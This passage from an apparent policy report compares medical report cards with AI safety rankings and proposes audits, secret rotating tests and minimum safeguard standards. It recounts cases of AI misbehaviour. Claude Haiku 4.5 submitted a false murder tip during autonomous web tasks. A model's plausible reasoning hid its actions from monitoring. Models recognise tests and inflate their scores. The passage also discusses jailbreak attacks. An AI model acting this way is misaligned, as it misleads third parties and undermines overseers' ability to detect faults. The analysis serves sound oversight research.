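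One case became international news anyway. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia site for tips about unsolved murders, suggesting it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

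The criticism of the delay is fair. But if Anthropic had kept quiet, the police would probably never have found out, and there would have been no headlines. A company that cared only about its reputation would learn to keep quiet.

The effect on a safety grade is less certain. The latest AI Safety Index used evidence collected up to early June, so it does not reflect any of these reports. In a later edition, experts might mark Anthropic down for its incident record but give it credit for its response and openness. But a simple count of incidents would penalise the company for searching for them.

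A developer can also look for faults and miss them. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. If a new model justifies its actions more plausibly than the last one, the number of known incidents could fall while the behaviour stays the same or gets worse.

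There is no documented case of an AI developer cutting back its testing to protect a safety grade. This would be hard to detect, because a company that never runs a test has no bad result to hide. The disappearance of trials with human volunteers would fit with developers protecting their grades, but the cost of those trials may be enough to explain it.

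## What does the medical record predict for AI rankings, and how should they be built?

Medical evidence can help predict how AI developers will respond to rankings only where developers resemble hospitals. The resemblance is closest in who holds the information. A developer knows far more about its models than its graders do, and it writes most of the policies, test reports and survey answers that they read, much as New York's hospitals filled in the forms used to calculate their own expected death rates. This makes gaming easier, but it also helps developers that want to improve, because they can see faults that outsiders can't. Like hospitals, developers also care about their reputations, which they can protect by fixing faults or by hiding them.

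### Where the comparison breaks down

One difference from medicine makes rankings more likely to lead to improvement in AI. A developer that repairs a safeguard can protect every user of the model at once, whereas a surgeon who learns a better technique helps only their own patients. The repairs may also not be hard, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed.

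Having so few AI companies makes improvement more likely when a ranking contains new test results, and gaming more likely when it grades documents. Journalists can name all nine companies in the AI Safety Index, which should increase the pressure on their reputations. But a company can also tailor its documents to a small panel whose members rarely change. Companies may also learn little from a ranking. The Pennsylvania surgeons Kolstad studied improved most when they learned something new about how they compared with their peers, whereas an AI company can already read its rivals' frameworks. It learns more from tests such as FAR.AI's, because companies had usually compared a model's safeguards only with those of their own previous model.

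The worst harms that AI rankings cover have not happened, so nobody can publish a rate for them. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose nine companies run the same risk of causing a catastrophe, and each operates for five years without one. At the usual 95% confidence level, the yearly risk could still be as high as about 6% per company, or 45% across the industry. Graders therefore have to rely on documents and staged tests, and they have no death counts to check these against. That makes gaming more likely. It also weakens the reward for real improvement, because a careful company can't show what it prevented.

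Private raters also lack New York's powers. The state could demand a hospital's records, check them against other databases and withdraw the hospital's permission to do heart surgery. An AI company can ignore a rater's questions, and it risks little by answering them too favourably, so refusals and gaming are both more likely than they were in New York.

An AI model that recognises a test can raise its developer's score even if the developer is honest, and medicine has no close equivalent. London's emergency departments moved resources during the week when assessors measured their waiting times, but that required a decision by managers.

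The best-known harm of medical report cards is that they lead doctors to refuse the sickest patients. This is less of a worry for AI, because a developer whose model refuses ordinary requests loses customers.

### Six predictions

The medical record suggests six predictions about AI rankings. The percentages are rough judgements of how likely each one is to hold.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
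|---|---|---|
| Published policies will improve before practice does | 85% | The first audits under Illinois law find that companies keep nearly all their safety promises, without having weakened them first |
| Companies that search hardest for incidents will report the most | 85% | An auditor searches every company's records in the same way and finds the most incidents at the companies that had reported the most |
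| Self-reported scores will rise fastest | 80% | By the end of 2028, scores on private outside tests have risen as much as scores that depend on companies' own answers |
| Low scorers will be less willing to cooperate | 80% | Over the next two editions of the AI Safety Index, companies with a grade below C answer the survey as often as the others |
| Concern for reputation will move companies more than lost customers | 70% | Companies with bad grades lose users to rivals with similar products and prices, and improve only after that |
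| A public minimum standard will change the weakest companies most | 60% | In July 2027 attackers can still break the newest models from Google DeepMind and xAI for under $300 |

AI companies' written policies will probably improve first, because a company can rewrite a document in a week. In medicine, scores for whether doctors followed recommended steps have improved more clearly than survival. Scotland shows what happened when an incentive was removed. In 2004, Britain began paying family doctors for meeting quality targets, and Scotland stopped in 2016 while England continued. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* found that, compared with England, recorded quality fell on 10 of 16 indicators within three years. The largest falls were in items that doctors recorded by ticking a box, such as foot screening for people with diabetes. Flu vaccination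 did not change. But control of blood pressure and blood sugar also got substantially worse, so the payments had probably affected more than paperwork. This is only indirect evidence about rankings, because the doctors were responding to money.

Hospitals that scanned more patients for blood clots looked worse when clots were counted, and counting incidents would probably make AI developers that search harder for them look worse too. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts has already had a similar effect.

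Self-reported scores rise easily because the company that benefits from a high score also supplies the answers. Some nursing homes inflated theirs. *In Search of Hospice Information* found that American hospices, which care for dying patients, averaged above 93% on all but one of their self-reported measures, with medians from 98% to 100%. The care may have been that good, but families can't use such scores to tell one hospice from another.

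American health plans with poor quality scores were more likely than high-scoring plans to stop publishing them. Economists had once argued that companies would disclose even poor results, because customers would assume the worst about any company that kept quiet. But of the 329 plans that published scores in 1997, 161 stopped the next year, and the odds of stopping were 3.6 times as high in the worst-scoring third as in the best. A year later, the odds were 5.7 times as high. Some hospices may also have withheld poor results, even though the government fined them for not reporting.

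The limited evidence from AI points the same way. All three companies graded C or better in the July 2026 AI Safety Index answered its survey, compared with two of the other six. If replies were unrelated to grades, a split this uneven would still occur about one time in eight. Replying can also raise a company's grade, so the relationship runs in both directions.

Patients rarely switched providers in response to medical scores, and AI customers have even less reason to switch developers over safety grades, since most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. When older Americans got report cards on their health plans, only the customer satisfaction ratings affected which plans they joined. Safety grades could still affect AI sales if large buyers, such as governments, start to demand good ones.

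The last prediction is the least certain. New York's hospitals responded much more to a public mark for high mortality than to one for low mortality, but they answered to a regulator, and xAI has let its grade fall without obvious consequences.

### Protect disclosure instead of leaving out the worst cases

The best-studied design change in medical report cards would do harm if AI raters copied it directly. New York stopped counting patients in shock in its report cards, and more of them probably got treatment as a result. An AI rater that did the same would leave out the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, which may account for most of the harm the rankings are meant to prevent.

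The exclusion helped because the score had discouraged useful treatment of patients who might well die. An AI score can discourage companies from looking for and admitting faults, so raters should protect candid disclosure instead.

Suppose a rater deducts one point for every incident a company reports, and outsiders would discover one in five of the incidents it hid. The company would score better on average by hiding incidents unless the rater deducted more than five points for each hidden incident that was discovered. If outsiders would discover only one in a hundred, which may be realistic for cases like Claude's false murder tip, the penalty would have to exceed 100 points. Few grading scales have room for that, so the deduction for an honest report has to be close to zero.

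A company could abuse this by reporting its incidents without fixing the faults behind them. To prevent that, the rater could protect only incidents that the company found itself, reported within a set time and fixed. Repeats of the same fault would count in full, as would serious injuries, which outsiders are more likely to discover anyway.

Some evidence suggests that giving credit for openness encourages organisations to publish. An American stroke registry invited hospitals to publish their scores in August 2019, and that autumn US News & World Report announced that its hospital rankings would give credit to those that did. Mullen and colleagues report that participation more than doubled afterwards. However, the scheme was new and would probably have grown anyway, and many of the hospitals that joined were already good. Credit can get companies to publish, but that doesn't mean they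 will become safer.

Outsiders who find faults need protection too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that confidentiality agreements can stop researchers from publishing weaknesses and that companies have an incentive to play down the findings. Testing a model's safeguards can also break its terms of use. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which does such testing, so he has an interest in the matter. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research, provided auditors follow established good practice. Even without a law, raters could give a company credit for promising not to sue such researchers and for letting them publish after a reasonable delay.

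### What an independent audit would need

New York compared hospitals' forms with patients' medical records, so it could show that most hospitals were not cheating. AI raters have no such check. Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access any customer has and depended on the companies' goodwill for more. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller safety frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits".

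Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. One example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and assess the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

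American states have begun to legislate for independent AI audits. Illinois is the first to require them, with annual audits of large developers from January 2028 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In September 2026 California created a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed a measure that would require audits (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

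A voluntary scheme will start sooner. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The agreement sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could keep its promise without ever completing one.

The Illinois audits will be stricter, but they also have a flaw. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that they check whether each company complies with its own standards. A company that makes ten demanding promises and keeps nine would therefore get a worse audit than one that makes two easy promises and keeps both. Companies that have already weakened their pledges to pause would have another reason to promise less. A rater could correct for this by grading the strength of a company's promises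 separately from its record of keeping them, and publishing both grades.

State officials may also lack access to the evidence. Illinois requires that auditors get all the material they need, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted report. New York's health department can inspect a hospital's records itself, whereas Illinois officials may have to trust an auditor the developer hired.

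The developer will usually pay that auditor, who may hope for more work. Other industries often limit auditors to getting 10% or 15% of their fees from any one client. That would be hard to copy in AI, since an auditor that worked equally for all nine companies in the AI Safety Index, and for nobody else, would get 11% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they examine, and want them paid in ways that don't make them directly dependent on those companies. One option would be for every developer to pay into a common fund and for a public body to choose who audits whom.

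Thorough audits will also be expensive. AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote them, wanted to raise $13 million to pay for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. That sum would not cover routine audits, because AVERI plans to run pilot audits, not to become the regular auditor (Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*). Some of its money came from employees of leading AI companies. They may well want closer scrutiny of their employers, but readers would need to know about the donations if AVERI ever rated those companies.

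Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A yearly audit could describe a model the company has already replaced. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding, such as the model version and its safeguards, and withdraw the finding once those conditions no longer hold. Auditors could still check slow-changing matters, such as who has the authority to stop a release, once a year.

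### Tests that developers can't prepare for

Researchers in Ontario's randomised trial sent nurses to read patients' charts so that hospitals couldn't game the data. An AI rater can similarly write and run its own tests and keep them secret. FAR.AI already holds back some of its attacks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies promise not to keep test questions or train on them, and that auditors add marked items that would later reveal whether a model had learned from the test.

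Publishing and replacing some of the questions each year would let outsiders check whether they are fair. A rater with a 400-question test could replace 100 questions each year and use the other 300 to compare results with the previous year's. If a model passes 95% of the old questions but only 85% of equally hard new ones, the old ones have probably leaked into its training data.

Raters should rotate the questions but keep the subjects the same, because the Scottish results suggest that people may pay less attention to a subject once it stops counting.

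The rater could cheat too, by seeing the results first and then choosing the measure that suits its argument. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they test.

None of this stops a model from recognising a test. A rater could publish how often each model showed signs of recognition and leave those runs out of the score. A model that recognised nearly every test would then have no score, which is better than a meaningless good one. Eventually auditors will need to examine samples of ordinary use, which requires the company's cooperation and protection for users' privacy. Even that may not be enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

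### Complete reporting

New York compared each hospital's list of patients with a statewide database to catch missing cases. A rater needs a similar check for missing models, because a developer may have many versions in use at once, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can show that the best-known model is well controlled but miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

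They want auditors to see how each company divides up its computing power. Those records could serve the same purpose as New York's database, because a large training run that matches no declared model would show that the list was incomplete. For published tests, developers could register every version in advance and agree to have all the results released, so that nobody could test 27 versions and publish only the luckiest score.

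Testing every minor version would cost too much. A rater could test all the widely used models and a random sample of the rest, then grade the company on the model with the lowest safety score among those capable of serious harm. An average would hide that model's score, even though an attacker can choose to use that model.

Complete reporting also means counting harmless requests. Medical publishers can discourage surgeons from refusing patients by tracking everyone with the illness. Scale Labs' FORTRESS leaderboard similarly gives each model one score for potentially harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests. But it ranks models by the first score and prints the second in brackets, so a model that refused everything could come first. A rater could instead set a limit on wrongful refusals and rank only the models that stay within it.

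Pooling three years of results made surgeons' scores more stable, but for AI it would mix a current model with several that few people still use. Medicine's fixed follow-up period would be more useful. If a rater counted incidents during the first 90 days after each release, a company couldn't look safer just because its model was newer.

### Minimum standards instead of ranks

A ranking always puts one company at the bottom, even if all of them are safe, and one at the top, even if none are. A minimum standard avoids both problems and removes the reward for small gains in rank, which may be due to chance.

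FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard. The standard lists attacks that a leading model should withstand. It relies entirely on defences that other developers already use, so it is hard for a company to claim that the standard is impossible to meet. The standard is also low. Some of the attacks that worked on the weakest models used techniques anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences change.

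FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This may be the most promising part of the proposal, because medical providers responded most clearly when someone with power over them used the score.

A standard built from existing defences can't require anything that no company has done yet. It suits safeguards against misuse, where the best companies are far ahead of the worst, but it wouldn't help with controlling AI that exceeds human abilities, where even the best companies get poor grades. Companies may also stop improving once they pass, or concentrate on the published attacks, much as English ambulance services recorded arrival times just under the eight-minute limit.

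Experts also haven't agreed on how strong safeguards should be. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to tell whether safeguards work, compare them between models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable. FAR.AI's measure, the cost of finding a reliable attack, is more useful for comparing safeguards than for the other two tasks. A $14,000 attack may be too expensive for a lone teenager but not for a criminal group.

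### Confidential feedback with a deadline

Surgeons in northern New England improved after they received their results privately and watched one another operate. Leivaditis and colleagues describe an older version of the same idea, the regular meetings where surgeons discuss deaths and complications to learn from them without assigning blame. OpenAI and Anthropic have started doing something similar by testing each other's systems, but as competitors they might hold back their most useful findings.

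Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary. Companies could correct factual errors in the draft, and auditors would record the changes companies requested. Restricting the full report keeps details that would help an attacker out of public view. It also gives the report to people who can order repairs, though this helps only if the board wants to know about the problems. The six companies in the White House agreement aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

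Private feedback alone may not be enough. In Wisconsin, hospitals with poor maternity scores were much less likely to act on a private report than on a public one. A rater could tell an AI company about a fault privately, then publish it after 90 days, or sooner if the company has fixed it. Some faults would need to stay private for longer, because publishing a weakness before it is fixed could help criminals.

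Raters could also test whether the threat of publication makes a difference. Nine companies are too few for a randomised trial, but a trial could randomise attacks instead. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable attacks on the two weakest models it tested. It could report all of them privately, choose half at random to publish after 90 days, and see which half the developers fixed first. One repair often blocks several similar attacks, so the researchers would have to group related attacks before randomising, which might leave only a few dozen groups. Even so, the trial would separate the effect of publicity from that of private feedback, which Ontario's bypass programme could not do.
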